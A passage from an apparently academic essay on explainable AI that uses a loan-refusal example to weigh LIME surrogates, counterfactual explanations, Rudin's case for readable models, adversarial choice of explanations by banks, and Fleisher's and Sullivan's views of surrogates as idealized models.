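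The first bank's model works by conjunction, but the surrogate represents it as a sum. Mittelstadt and colleagues make this criticism more generally, using an example adapted from Miller's arthropods. A person will believe that a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A linear model has to represent this belief as depending wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both, and none of these describes the belief.

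The sum gives the right decisions for the refused applicant, but this depends on the threshold. If the bank had refused everyone with a score of 0.3 or more, the surrogate's score of 0.33 after removing one factor would still have meant refusal, while the model's score of 0.2 would have meant approval.

Whether the surrogate passes Woodward's test therefore depends on which output it must match, the decision or the score, and how closely. In Buijsman's version, $G$ must come within a chosen margin of the model's output for the actual input and for at least one other input with a different output. The two-factor surrogate passes if the output is the decision. If the output is the score, the surrogate is off by 0.07 for the actual application and by 0.13 after either single change, so it passes with a margin of 0.15 and fails with a margin of 0.1. The one-factor surrogate, $0.17+0.5\cdot\text{debt}$,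 is off by 0.23 for the actual application and fails with either margin.

There is also some disagreement about what LIME provides. Buijsman holds that methods which only rank features by importance do not give full explanations, because they show which variables matter but not how they influence the output. White and d'Avila Garcez credit LIME with producing an equation, one of the things they think an explanation needs. Both can be right, since the whole equation gives an applicant a generalization to apply, while a list of important features may not.

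Other foils are more of a problem for LIME. Miller lists several kinds of contrast distinguished by the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, including contrasts between two objects and between two times. Suppose a neighbour with equally high debt but a long job history got the loan, and the applicant asks why the bank treated them differently. By Peter Lipton's condition, the answer is the applicant's short job history and not their debt, because the neighbour's debt is just as high. Now suppose the applicant asks why the same bank rejected them this year but approved them last year, when their job history was also short but their debt was moderate. The answer is debt. LIME produces the same two equal bars whichever question the applicant asks.

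With K = 1, the surrogate keeps either debt or job history, so it gives only one of the two correct answers to why the bank refused rather than approved. If Miller is right that people expect an explanation to select among causes, leaving one out is not a fault in itself, but this selection is arbitrary. If the surrogate keeps only debt, an applicant who cannot reduce their debt but will soon have been in the same job for long enough would never learn that waiting might help. That surrogate also cannot explain why the neighbour got a loan, because it predicts refusal for the neighbour.

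Most of this can be fixed if someone states the foil, including the score that separates the outcomes or the case the applicant has in mind. If a model has three outputs, such as refusal, a smaller loan and the full loan, a feature that raises the refusal score may lower the score of either alternative. LIME could address a chosen foil if the user had it fit the difference between two scores, since it only needs numbers to fit.

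Someone also has to check the counterfactuals on the model itself. White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, does this. Like LIME, it fits a weighted regression around one case, but it also searches for inputs that actually change the model's outcome, includes them in the regression, and reports the equation's error on each. In one of their examples, a neural network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing that person's record to "married" raises the network's output to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicts 0.61, so CLEAR reports an error of 0.04. For the loan surrogate, the error would be 0.13 for either change.

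CLEAR's equations may also contain interaction terms, which LIME's standard surrogate lacks. One such term is enough to reproduce the first bank's model exactly:

$$g=0.1+0.1\cdot\text{debt}+0.1\cdot\text{history}+0.6\cdot\text{debt}\cdot\text{history}$$

The last term counts only when both factors are present, and it takes the score over the threshold. This is enough to answer the applicant's question. The bank refused the loan rather than approving it because high debt and a short job history occurred together, and it would have approved the loan if either had been absent. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that equations with such terms may be too complex for non-technical users, and suggest that a bank customer may want only part of the full explanation.

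### Counterfactual explanations as an alternative

A counterfactual explanation starts from the foil. Mittelstadt and colleagues write the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed as

$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(c)-T\bigr)^2+d(c,x)$$

Here $x$ is the actual application, $c$ is a changed one, $T$ is the score the applicant wanted, and $d$ is the distance between the two applications. A large $\lambda$ heavily penalizes missing the target, so the search looks for a $c$ that reaches $T$ and is otherwise as close to $x$ as possible. The score $f(c)$ comes from the model itself, not a surrogate, so the statement "with moderate debt, your score would have been 0.2" is exact.

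The difficulty then lies in choosing $c$. The refused applicant's two counterfactuals are equally close if each counts as one change. In practice, the choice may depend on how the designer compares a thousand pounds of debt with a year of employment. White and d'Avila Garcez list the criteria designers commonly use: the change should be one the person can make, small, confined to a few features, plausible given the training data, and quick to compute. These criteria can conflict. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that a single alternative may not be the one the person cares about.

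Even a well-chosen counterfactual may be poor advice, because the search changes one feature and holds the others fixed, while in practice changing one may change others. For example, an applicant who takes a better-paid job to pay off debt will also have spent less time in their current job. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, whom White and d'Avila Garcez cite on this point, proposed modelling the causal links between a person's features, but admitted that those links are rarely known.

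Buijsman's more basic objection is that a counterfactual explains only when it suggests a generalization. If a baseball breaks a window, learning that the window would have survived a slower ball is helpful because the listener infers that a ball breaks glass above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have hit the ground first. Without the physics, the listener learns almost nothing from this second counterfactual about why the window broke.

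Loan applicants will also infer a rule, and it may be wrong. White and d'Avila Garcez imagine a Mr Jones, whose bank refused him a loan on an income of $32,000 but would have approved it on $35,000. He might conclude that every extra dollar helps. But his income may make no difference until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrols on an MBA. Buijsman cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the system's behaviour than people given no explanation. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the behaviour.

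In the loan example, showing both counterfactuals would work nearly as well as showing the equation. Someone who learns that either change would have secured the loan can infer that the refusal required both factors. This works because each factor has only two values. If income and debt were given as amounts of money, a few counterfactuals would not cover every case, and a person whose income was not covered would have to guess.

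### Objections from philosophers

Räz denies that all explanations are contrastive. The question "Why did this person get this prediction?" has no explicit foil, and if the model is simple enough, such as a linear model with few variables, describing the whole model answers the question completely. An applicant might also ask which input produced the score. This is not a why-question in form, but Räz counts the answer as a partial explanation, and it would matter to an applicant whose debt the bank had recorded wrongly.

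Miller reports that most authors in the area think every why-question has at least an implicit foil, and that people are good at inferring it. But Van Bouwel and Weber think people ask some questions out of curiosity about how a fact came about, and that the answer to these is an unbroken chain of causes with no foil.

Räz's more practical worry is about who chooses the contrast. The question "What would you have to change to get the loan?" treats the model as fixed, when the model may be what needs explaining. An applicant might do better to ask why the bank uses this model rather than another, or why it trained the model on these data. Neither a surrogate fitted to one model's outputs nor a counterfactual about the applicant can help with such questions. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who favour contrastive explanations, see a related danger that an explainer can choose explanations that discourage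 people from contesting a decision. This is a good reason to let the applicant choose the foil, or ask without one, but it does not seem to be a reason to drop the contrastive test once the applicant has a foil in mind.

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues against the assumption that complex models lack explanations. It considers four standard accounts from the philosophy of science, in which an explanation deduces the outcome from laws and particular facts, infers it from statistical laws, traces the causal processes that led to it, or describes a mechanism of parts and activities. In all four, an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes, so a deductive explanation could have a million premises.

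Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a neural network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. The classification follows from a list of every weight and connection, the numbers that encode one image, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable class. Hardly anyone could understand such an explanation, but they still count it as one, because understanding depends on the person and whether something is an explanation does not. They call it interpretation when someone turns an explanation into a more understandable one. LIME does this by restricting the explanation to a few cases and approximating it.

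A defender of the contrastive view can accept much of this. The complete list of weights settles what the model would have done with any other application, so it contains the answer to every contrastive question about inputs, though the answer is hard to extract. The two sides disagree about irrelevant material. Erasmus and colleagues accept that adding irrelevant premises to a deduction makes the explanation worse, perhaps much worse, but not that it stops being an explanation. Peter Lipton holds that a fact that is equally true of the foil does not answer the question at all. If the model is secret, an applicant does not receive the list of weights. An applicant who does receive it has an explanation by Erasmus and colleagues' standard, but by Lipton's still has to find the part that answers their question.

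### Whether outputs have causes

Peter Lipton and Woodward both wrote about causes, but Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that strictly speaking a machine learning model contains none. A trained model is software that approximates a mathematical function, and software is an abstract specification that many different computers can run. When a computer runs the model, electrical events in the chip do cause other events. But those events belong to one run on one machine, which may have a fault, and the applicant wants to know about the model. Erasmus and colleagues had treated feeding an image into a network as a causal process, which Buijsman thinks confuses the model with its implementation.

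Most of the why-question still applies without the reference to causes. The output still depends on the input, since a different application could have received a different score. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that changing a model's input can meet them. The change replaces the old value, whatever produced it, and can affect the output only through the model. Counterfactuals about mathematics are usually awkward, because two plus two could not have been five. Counterfactuals about a model's inputs are simpler, because anyone with access to the model can run it on the changed input and see the result.

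The direction of explanation carries over less easily. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, because causes run one way, whereas mathematical relations need not. Methods that search for counterfactuals calculate backwards, from a desired score to the application that would produce it, so one could say that the debt would have been moderate had the score been 0.2. Some philosophers reply that many inputs could produce a given output, so the backward counterfactual has no definite answer. Buijsman rejects this reply because a precise enough measure of distance can single out one input.

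Buijsman's own answer is that the order of execution lets debt explain the score and not the reverse. In every run, the computer must have the input before it can calculate the output. Changing the input can change the output, but overwriting the output at the end leaves the input as it was. So high debt and short job history together still answer the applicant's question, provided that "because" means this kind of dependence.

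The same reasoning applies to some of the questions Räz wanted to keep open. A model also depends on its training data, and Buijsman gives the example of face recognition systems that were far less accurate for people with darker skin. The question was why the accuracy gap was so large rather than much smaller, and the answer was that the training data consisted mainly of lighter-skinned faces. Developers reduced the gap by making the data more representative.

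The applicant may want to know what justified the refusal rather than what it depended on. Miller mentions Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why": "how come?", as in why planets are round, and "what for?", as in why ball bearings are round. The two-factor answer explains how the refusal came about. A justification would require a reason, and *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that current explanation methods cannot give reasons.

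## The view that surrogates cannot say why a prediction was made

Other critics doubt that a surrogate can explain even how a prediction came about. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) start from a user rather than a theory of explanation. The user, Alice, has no special knowledge of computer science. Her spam filter, a trained machine learning model, has marked an email as spam. Renftle and colleagues ask which of her seven questions current explanation algorithms can answer.

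| Alice's question | Verdict on explanation algorithms |
|---|---|
| Why did the filter classify this email as spam? | No answer, because they ignore how developers created the filter |
| How does the filter distinguish spam from other email? | They can answer this |
| What distinguishes the two groups in the training data? | Only as a by-product of describing how a filter does it |
| How does the filter work? | No answer, because this includes how developers created it |
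| Does it work like the filter Alice used before? | Trivial, because two complex models hardly ever work alike |
| Why does it disagree with Alice about this email? | Trivial, because a complex model is unlikely to judge email as a person does |
| What distinguishes spam from normal email in general? | No answer, because this is about the world and not about a model |

The remaining question is how the filter distinguishes spam from other email. Renftle and colleagues generalize it by asking how one can represent any model "as a simple function that uses interpreted attributes". Interpreted attributes are terms people can understand, such as words, so LIME's objective is one attempt to answer the question.

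Renftle and colleagues think this modest result should lower expectations. Explaining a model may not make people trust it, though researchers often assume it will. Alice might trust the filter because of its past performance or its maker's reputation, and an explanation might fail to convince her.

### Whether the answer must mention training

The first verdict in the table matters most because a local explanation is meant to answer that question. Renftle and colleagues reason that the filter's classifications result from how developers built it: which emails they collected, which kinds of function they considered, and how an algorithm chose among those functions. LIME uses none of this information, so it cannot answer the question.

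But Alice may be asking about the email rather than the filter's history. Suppose the filter marks an email as spam whenever it contains the word "money". Then "because it contains 'money'" tells Alice why this email went to spam, whether the filter learned the rule from a million emails or a programmer typed it in. Training explains why the filter has the rule, which is a different question. Similarly, a doctor can explain a fever by an infection without knowing where the patient caught it.

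Asking why a filter caught an email can be a question about the email or about the filter, and stating the foil, the case used for comparison, shows which is meant. If Alice asks why the filter caught this email but let another one through, training cannot be the answer, because the same trained filter judged both. If she asks why this filter caught an email that her old filter would have let through, the answer must lie in the filters, because the email is the same, and how developers built them becomes relevant.

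Renftle and colleagues partly concede this. They call Alice's first question ambiguous and accept that, on one reading, a counterfactual could answer it. Giving a counterfactual requires no knowledge of training, but they treat such knowledge as necessary when they rule the question out.

They also dismiss the question about disagreement too quickly. Alice may know that the filter doesn't judge email as she does and still want to know what made the difference this time. If the email was from her sister about the cost of a holiday, learning that the filter reacted to the word "money" would answer her question.

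A surrogate cannot explain how training led a model to make a particular prediction. It can answer questions about how the input affected the prediction, but those answers are only as accurate as its description of how the model treats similar inputs.

### The rationalization objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks surrogates often misdescribe why a model made a prediction. Rudin writes that explanations of a black-box model "must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, add that the rationale a surrogate gives may not be the actual reason for a prediction, or be causally connected to it. They call the result "ersatz understanding", because people are likely to think they understand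 the model better when they don't.

This is the rationalization objection. It has three premises:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the black-box model.
2. It matches the model's outputs imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably gives no significant understanding of the model.

If all three are true, surrogates probably give no significant understanding. This conclusion is milder than the wording of Rudin or Babic and colleagues, so it is easier to defend. On this view, people may learn something from a surrogate, but too little for its intended purposes.

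The loan surrogate with two factors has both defects, since it represents a conjunction as a sum and none of its scores is exact.

Rudin's main example of the first defect comes from criminal justice. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary score, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race was a factor in that model even after controlling for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, a surrogate that used race as a stand-in for those two features could reproduce the scores well but would misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them.

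LIME is less prone to this error. ProPublica used data on real defendants, whose race, age and criminal history are correlated. Tabular LIME varies each column separately, so a column that the model ignores should get a weight close to zero. The loan surrogate makes a different error. It identifies the right factors but combines them in the wrong way.

Rudin also argues that a surrogate which agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people cannot trust it if they cannot tell when it is wrong. This is a serious problem for a surrogate of the whole model. With a local surrogate, someone who has access to the model can at least compare the two outputs for the case being explained. In principle, a local surrogate could also match the bank's model exactly for all applicants similar to this one, and the bank would still need the model for everyone else.

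Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph, marking the areas an image classifier relied on for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps look almost identical, so they cannot explain why the classifier chose one label over the other. A developer who shows only the map for the correct label may give people false confidence in the classifier.

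LIME's surrogates usually have the first two defects, so the objection depends on the third premise. Babic and colleagues are concerned with a model's inner workings, and they are largely right about these, because two models can produce the same outputs by different calculations. But the refused applicant may only want to know whether less debt would have changed the decision. For that, the surrogate has to predict the model's behaviour correctly, which it can do without copying the calculation.

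In a related reply, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations may not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still improve people's functional understanding, or knowledge of what a system does rather than how it does it. It also argues that such explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Other philosophers reject the third premise because scientists learn from models that contain deliberate falsehoods.

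Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations". This would at least warn the applicant that the two bars describe how scores vary among similar applications, and that the model may have calculated the score in some other way.

### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin proposes using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead. The explanation is then exact, because it is the calculation that produced the decision. For example, CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced a model from records in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this model is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than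 130 factors. With that many factors, a 1% error rate in data entry would put at least one error in more than half of the COMPAS forms.

CORELS solves a version of this problem:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of readable models, $n$ is the number of training cases, and $\text{size}(f)$ is the number of rules. If $\lambda$, the penalty per rule, is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Like LIME's objective, the formula adds a penalty for error to a penalty for complexity, but LIME measures error against another model's outputs, while CORELS measures it against what happened to people.

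Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than black boxes, especially for data in tables with meaningful columns, although many developers believe they are. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well, and one that Rudin had worked on won a prize.

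Rudin also gives a general reason to expect this. The Rashomon set contains all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one for a given dataset. When the data are limited, this set may be large and varied, in which case it probably includes a readable model. The argument is only that such a model is likely to exist, and Rudin admits that finding one can require heavy computation and expert knowledge.

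Recent evidence on tabular data supports Rudin. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared ten models that used survey answers to identify which of 442,067 people in the United States had had a heart attack. One was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features, all of which people can inspect. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random person who has had a heart attack higher than a random person who has not.

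The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the best model 0.8440, a difference well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. It also made predictions for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the best model took over 19 minutes. But ordinary logistic regression reached 0.8405, so this survey apparently contained few patterns that only a complex model could use. With 37 features, the explainable boosting machine is not simulatable, though people can inspect each part.

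Readability also helped the researchers see a source of unfairness. With a single threshold, the model detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Its curves and pair terms showed how sex affected the scores, partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. The researchers reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing the curves and terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex. However, setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and a black-box model allows that too.

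Someone who follows Rudin's advice still has to choose a readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 methods for building readable models on 216 tabular datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, such as loan decisions. Methods that search for very compact models took significantly longer to train.

Accurate interpretable models are harder to build for images and other complex data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that deep neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, although additive models remain competitive with them on tabular data. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and says they are about as accurate as the networks they came from. Babic and colleagues expect interpretable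 models to bring a real loss of accuracy in image recognition and genetic analysis.

For this reason, Babic and colleagues reject surrogates, but they do not always prefer readable models. If a neural network is better at detecting irregular heartbeats, they would let doctors use it without any explanation and want regulators to rely more on clinical trials. But if a model decides which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, they prefer a readable one even if it is somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear criteria in advance. A loan decision seems closer to the dialysis case, and it usually relies on tabular data, so Rudin's alternative of using a readable model is especially strong there.

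Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid a black-box model whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The other, weaker rule would require any organisation that introduces a black-box model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Either might help future applicants, but someone a black-box model has already refused would still need an explanation of that decision.

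### When the bank chooses the explanation

A bank and a refused applicant often want different things from an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast this with cooperative situations, such as when developers look for faults in their own model. A developer gains nothing from a misleading explanation, but a bank that expects a legal challenge has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to contest.

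The bank can do this without lying, because it has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation algorithms on the same prediction by the same model and got different results for which features mattered most. The bank can also change an algorithm's settings, such as the kernel width in LIME, or choose the group of people SHAP compares the applicant with. In a small constructed example, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all the credit from one feature to another by changing only that group.

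Counterfactuals offer even more choice. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In the loan example, if the applicant's job history is short because of an illness, a bank that wants to avoid a discrimination claim can set K = 1 and report only the debt.

The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even for those predictions. Rudin's argument about the Rashomon set implies that if many models are equally accurate, a bank may be able to find a readable one among them. But the bank may also be able to pick the model whose reasons are easiest to defend. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that has tested this.

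Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, but that doesn't make every answer equally good. Each of the 100 counterfactuals is a true statement about what the model would have done. The bank has power because it chooses which of them the applicant hears, and it has less of it if the applicant can choose the question. Babic and colleagues similarly suggest that people in health care could ask for a model's output on altered inputs.

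An outside examiner could limit the bank's freedom, but Bordt and colleagues think the bank's explanations would then be redundant. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to submit cases and see the outputs, and that access is enough to test the model for discrimination directly. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner could verify that the bank ran LIME properly, but not that LIME's explanation was more correct than SHAP's.

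This is a strong argument against relying on explanations that the bank selects, but a weaker one against surrogates in general. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner's tests might resemble explanation algorithms, and insist only that the examiner should design and run them, so an examiner could fit a surrogate too. Bordt and colleagues also leave open how many legal questions an examiner could settle just by submitting cases.

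### Why a correct explanation of a model may be wrong about the world

Renftle and colleagues set aside Alice's question about what distinguishes spam in general because it concerns the world, not a model. Scientists often try to answer such questions by training a model on a phenomenon and then explaining the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that this cannot work without further evidence. Scientists can check that the model is reliable, meaning its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes what the model relies on. Neither check shows that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

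Oh and Jin describe three cases, each harder to detect than the last. In the first, other researchers had trained neural networks to detect covid-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an image. These markers were informative only because the images of infected and uninfected people came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

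In the second case, the misleading clue, perhaps the way the patient is positioned for the X-ray, accompanies the disease in every image available for testing. A model that responds to position would then make the same predictions on those images as one that responds to diseased tissue. To tell the models apart, researchers would need an unusual case, such as a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and they would have to know enough about the disease to look for such a case or create it.

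In the third case, the model is right about every possible input. Two such models can still produce the same outputs by different steps, and perhaps only one of them works as nature does. Both can have faithful explanations, so a scientist who has the right model holds a true belief about how nature works only by luck.

Oh and Jin still think that these explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that established theory or independent evidence supports the hypotheses or scientists can test them. Many researchers go further and use the explanations to draw conclusions about the data rather than the model. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found this in 42% of 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They then simulated data with known, simple linear relationships between the features and the outcome. The explanations typically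 failed to match these relationships, often even on whether a feature raised or lowered the outcome, and the match got worse as the number of features grew.

Part of the trouble with SHAP is that it measures a feature's contribution relative to the average, rather than the effect of increasing that feature. In a linear model, a feature's share is its effect multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose each extra £1,000 of debt raises the refusal score by 0.01 and the average debt is £20,000. Someone who owes £15,000 gets a share of 0.01 × (15 − 20) = −0.05. The share is correctly negative, because the score is lower than it would have been with average debt. But a researcher would be wrong to take the minus sign to mean that more debt lowers the score.

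Ragodos and colleagues found ways to improve the match, such as dividing each SHAP share by the person's difference from the average, but none removed the problem. They too recommend using the explanations only to propose hypotheses.

A surrogate can still explain a prediction, since Oh and Jin assume that the explanation is faithful to the model. But the applicant can't infer the causes of default from that explanation. A surrogate may correctly show that high debt raised the refusal score even if debt doesn't make people more likely to default. Paying off the debt would then get the applicant the loan without making them more likely to repay it.

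## The view that surrogates explain as idealized scientific models do

The rationalization objection depends on its third premise, that a surrogate probably gives people no significant understanding if it computes a different function from the model and matches it imperfectly. The philosopher Will Fleisher rejected this premise in 2022. Scientists often learn a great deal from models that work differently from the things they represent and predict them imperfectly. If LIME's surrogates are false in the same useful way, they can explain the model despite these two defects.

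### What the ideal gas law leaves out

An idealization is a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model that helps people understand what the model is about. The usual example is the ideal gas law:

$$PV=nRT$$

The ideal gas law is $PV = nRT$, where $P$ is the pressure of a gas, $V$ its volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ its temperature and $R$ a constant. The law helps explain why a balloon swells as it rises into thinner air. Physicists derive it by treating molecules as tiny elastic balls that take up almost no space and never attract one another, although real molecules take up space and attract one another.

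The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods with two extra constants, $a$ for attraction and $b$ for size:

$$\left(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V-nb)=nRT$$

For 44 grams of carbon dioxide in a 25-litre container at 27 °C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 0.994 bar. For the same gas compressed into half a litre at the same temperature, they give about 50 bar and 40 bar. The ideal gas law's false assumptions are harmless in a thin gas but cause serious errors in a dense one. Physicists know roughly where the law stops working, so they can rely on it elsewhere.

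Other idealizations depart much further from the truth. A vampire bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not, which is odd behaviour for natural selection to produce. Biologists explain it with a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. In the model, the bats always meet in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinitely large population, none of which is true of real bats. But these assumptions remove the effects of chance and of sexual reproduction, which would otherwise make the long-run benefit of sharing hard to see.

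### Fleisher's three benefits

Fleisher draws on the philosopher Angela Potochnik's account of understanding. On this account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another, and it may have exceptions. Understanding also comes in degrees. A climate scientist understands wildfires better than someone who knows only that heat and drought make them more frequent, but the second person still understands something. Similarly, a loan applicant could understand a refusal to a useful degree without following the bank's calculation.

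Fleisher argues that idealizations help people understand in three ways, and that LIME's surrogates do the same.

The first sign of idealization is simplification. The ideal gas law is easier to use than the van der Waals equation, and a person can work out a LIME surrogate with pen and paper. Fleisher concedes that this proves little by itself, because anyone can invent a simple model that is plainly false. Simplicity is a sign of idealization only if the model also has other virtues, such as making good predictions. This matters in practice because post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models in research by Adebayo and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues cite.

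The second benefit is flagging, which means using an obvious falsehood to mark something as irrelevant. When a physicist sets the interactions between molecules to zero, other physicists know this is false and take it to mean that the interactions make no important difference here. LIME also gives features a weight of zero, and in photographs it greys out the patches it treats as unimportant. Those patches may well enter the model's calculation, but the user learns that they had little effect on this output.

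The comparison is weaker here than Fleisher suggests. A physicist sets a quantity to zero after finding that it hardly matters, whereas LIME can give a feature a weight of zero just because the explanation already has its maximum number of features. In the loan example with K = 1, job history gets no weight even though the bank would have approved the loan without that factor. Flagging also works only if the reader recognises the falsehood, and a loan applicant will probably assume that a missing feature played no part in the decision.

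The third benefit of an idealization is that it can isolate one pattern by leaving out other things that matter. The model of the bats leaves out sexual reproduction because the effects of reproduction would obscure the pattern that interests biologists. LIME covers small changes to the input and leaves out the effects of drastic ones. Fleisher thinks this suits an applicant, who would rather hear about the benefit of a slightly higher income than about the benefit of an enormous change in their existing loans.

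LIME's default settings for tabular data serve this purpose only in part. They measure distance by how many features have moved into a different range, regardless of how far each value has moved. A copy of the application with debt in the lowest quarter therefore counts as no more distant than one with debt in the second-highest quarter. Copies with fewer changed features still get more weight when the surrogate is fitted, but copies with smaller changes to each feature do not.

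Fleisher also considers a more basic doubt about how anyone can know that a surrogate describes a black-box model correctly if nobody fully understands that model. Fleisher replies that scientists face the same difficulty with climate or subatomic particles, and judge their models by how well they predict and explain. People who test surrogates have one advantage, because they can run the black-box model on as many altered inputs as they like, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of bats.

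Fleisher claims only that a surrogate's falsehoods are no reason in principle to reject it, not that current methods pass such tests. LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered most, attackers can fool some methods, and successful uses may be rare. *Idealization and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022), a conference abstract, adds that the right idealizations depend on the model and the audience, and that this should guide the choice of method.

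### Sullivan's challenge

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood is not the problem, but objects that Fleisher shows only that methods such as LIME are meant to idealize. They might still fail, as a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution did. To save computation, the national health institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the simplification. Like the gas law, the model was simplified by a deliberate falsehood, but this one concerned something that mattered.

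Sullivan proposes checking an explanation in stages. It can fail at any stage, or because the stages do not fit together.

| Stage | What researchers must decide or check | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for, and how closely it must match the model | Understanding the refusal, or getting a loan next time |
| Idealization practice | What kind of falsehood to use, and why it suits the purpose | Leaving out whatever made no difference to the refusal |
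| Ideals and rules | What counts as success, and how to test for it | Changing the omitted factors to see whether the bank still refuses |
| Presentation to users | Whether people grasp the purpose and the limits | Telling the applicant that the bars describe only similar applications |

The last stage rarely arises in physics, because people who use the gas law usually know where it is false, but an applicant who sees two bars does not know where the surrogate is false.

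For the second stage, Sullivan assumes that explanation methods practise minimalist idealization, as the philosopher Michael Strevens describes it. A minimalist model keeps the difference-makers, the features whose change would change the outcome, and distorts only the rest. The gas law meets this standard in a thin gas, and physicists can show that it does by putting the interactions back:

$$\frac{PV}{nRT}=1+B\,\frac{n}{V}+C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2+\cdots$$

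The terms with $B$, $C$ and so on represent interactions between molecules. When the gas is thin, $n/V$ is small, so these terms almost vanish and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law.

A surrogate needs a comparable test, and Sullivan considers three rules. Let $b$ be the black-box model and $e$ the explanation model. The first rule, *map*, requires them to give the same output for every input:

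$$b(x)=e(x)\quad\text{for all }x$$

The second rule, *elimination*, concerns the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Call the set of these features $I_e$, and let $X$ be all the features of the case. Removing any of the irrelevant features, alone or together, must leave the model's decision unchanged:

$$b(X-Y)=b(X)\quad\text{for all }Y\subseteq I_e$$

The third rule, *prob*, relaxes either of the others, and requires only that it hold with a probability above some threshold $t$.

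### The rules applied to the loan

The one-factor surrogate keeps debt and represents job history as irrelevant. But removing the short job history lowers the bank's score from 0.9 to 0.2 and changes the refusal to an approval. The surrogate therefore fails elimination because, like the Dutch model, it distorts a difference-maker.

The two-factor surrogate passes trivially because it omits nothing. Any surrogate could pass this way if K were large enough, so minimalist idealization also requires the fewest features that still produce the decision. The two-factor surrogate meets this requirement too, because neither factor alone leads to refusal. It also passes map if the output is the decision, since it gets all four variants right, but it fails if the output is the score, since none of its scores is exact.

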